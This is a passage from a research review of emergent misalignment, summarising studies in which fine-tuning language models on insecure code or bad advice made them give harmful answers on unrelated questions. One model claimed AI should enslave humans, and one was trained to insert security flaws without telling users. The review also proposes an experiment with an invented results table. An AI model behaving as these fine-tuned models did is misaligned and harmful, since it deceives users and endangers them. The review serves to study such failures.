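Training a model on a narrow task can also make it harmful outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

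The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so its problem differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found. It misbehaved when people asked it something innocent. The apparent purpose of the code also mattered, because the same flawed code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the user in the training examples requested it for a security class.

Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it unsafe in others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at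 OpenAI (2025) found the same pattern with wrong advice in several fields, including health, law and car repair.

These researchers deliberately wrote or generated bad advice for their experiments. An outdated guideline is also wrong, but experts wrote it in good faith, and the security-class result suggests that this difference could matter. Shi and colleagues used unscreened answers, which are closer to what a developer might train on. They tested the resulting models only on medicine, so it is unknown whether those models also gave worse advice about money.

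The damage seems easy to reverse, at least in these experiments. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to misbehave from insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour they measured. Correct examples from a different field also worked.

### Whether good training spreads as readily as bad

The reversal doesn't show that good training spreads as easily as bad. GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the good examples may have restored its earlier behaviour. Teaching careful behaviour to a model that never had it could take much more training. The medical models that Han and colleagues trained are closer to that case, but they learned from refusals, not from good specialist advice.

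Correct answers don't seem to be enough to preserve safety. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets are mostly harmless and helpful, yet training on them weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. One explanation that fits all these results is that models learn a general way of responding, such as complying, refusing or giving reckless advice, and carry it into other fields. If so, training on accurate drug facts might do little for safety, while examples of a doctor asking about allergies before recommending a drug might do more. Gekhman and colleagues suggested something similar about factual accuracy, that learning unfamiliar facts also teaches a model to guess.

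A fair comparison of good and harmful training needs a starting model whose safety score can rise or fall. Betley and colleagues' starting model gave no harmful answers on their main questions, so good training could not have improved its score. Researchers could instead start with a model that gives safe financial advice about half the time. They would train one copy on careful medical advice and another on harmful medical advice, using the same questions and keeping the answers similar in length. They would train two more copies on financial advice, one on careful advice and the other on harmful advice.

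Suppose safe financial answers start at 50% and the four copies score as follows:

| Training | Safe financial answers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful medical advice | 60% | +10 |
| Careful financial advice | 80% | +30 |
| Harmful medical advice | 30% | −20 |
| Harmful financial advice | 10% | −40 |

In this invented case, the transfer ratio would be 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33, for careful advice and 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, for harmful advice, so harmful advice would transfer more readily.

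A fifth copy, trained on accurate medical facts that involve no decisions about risk, would show whether correctness alone has any effect. The test for every copy should also include harmless financial questions that sound risky, such as how short selling works, because a model that refused these would look safer without judging risk any better. Repeating the experiment on a model with no earlier safety training would help show whether training on careful advice can teach safe behaviour or only restore what a model had already learned.
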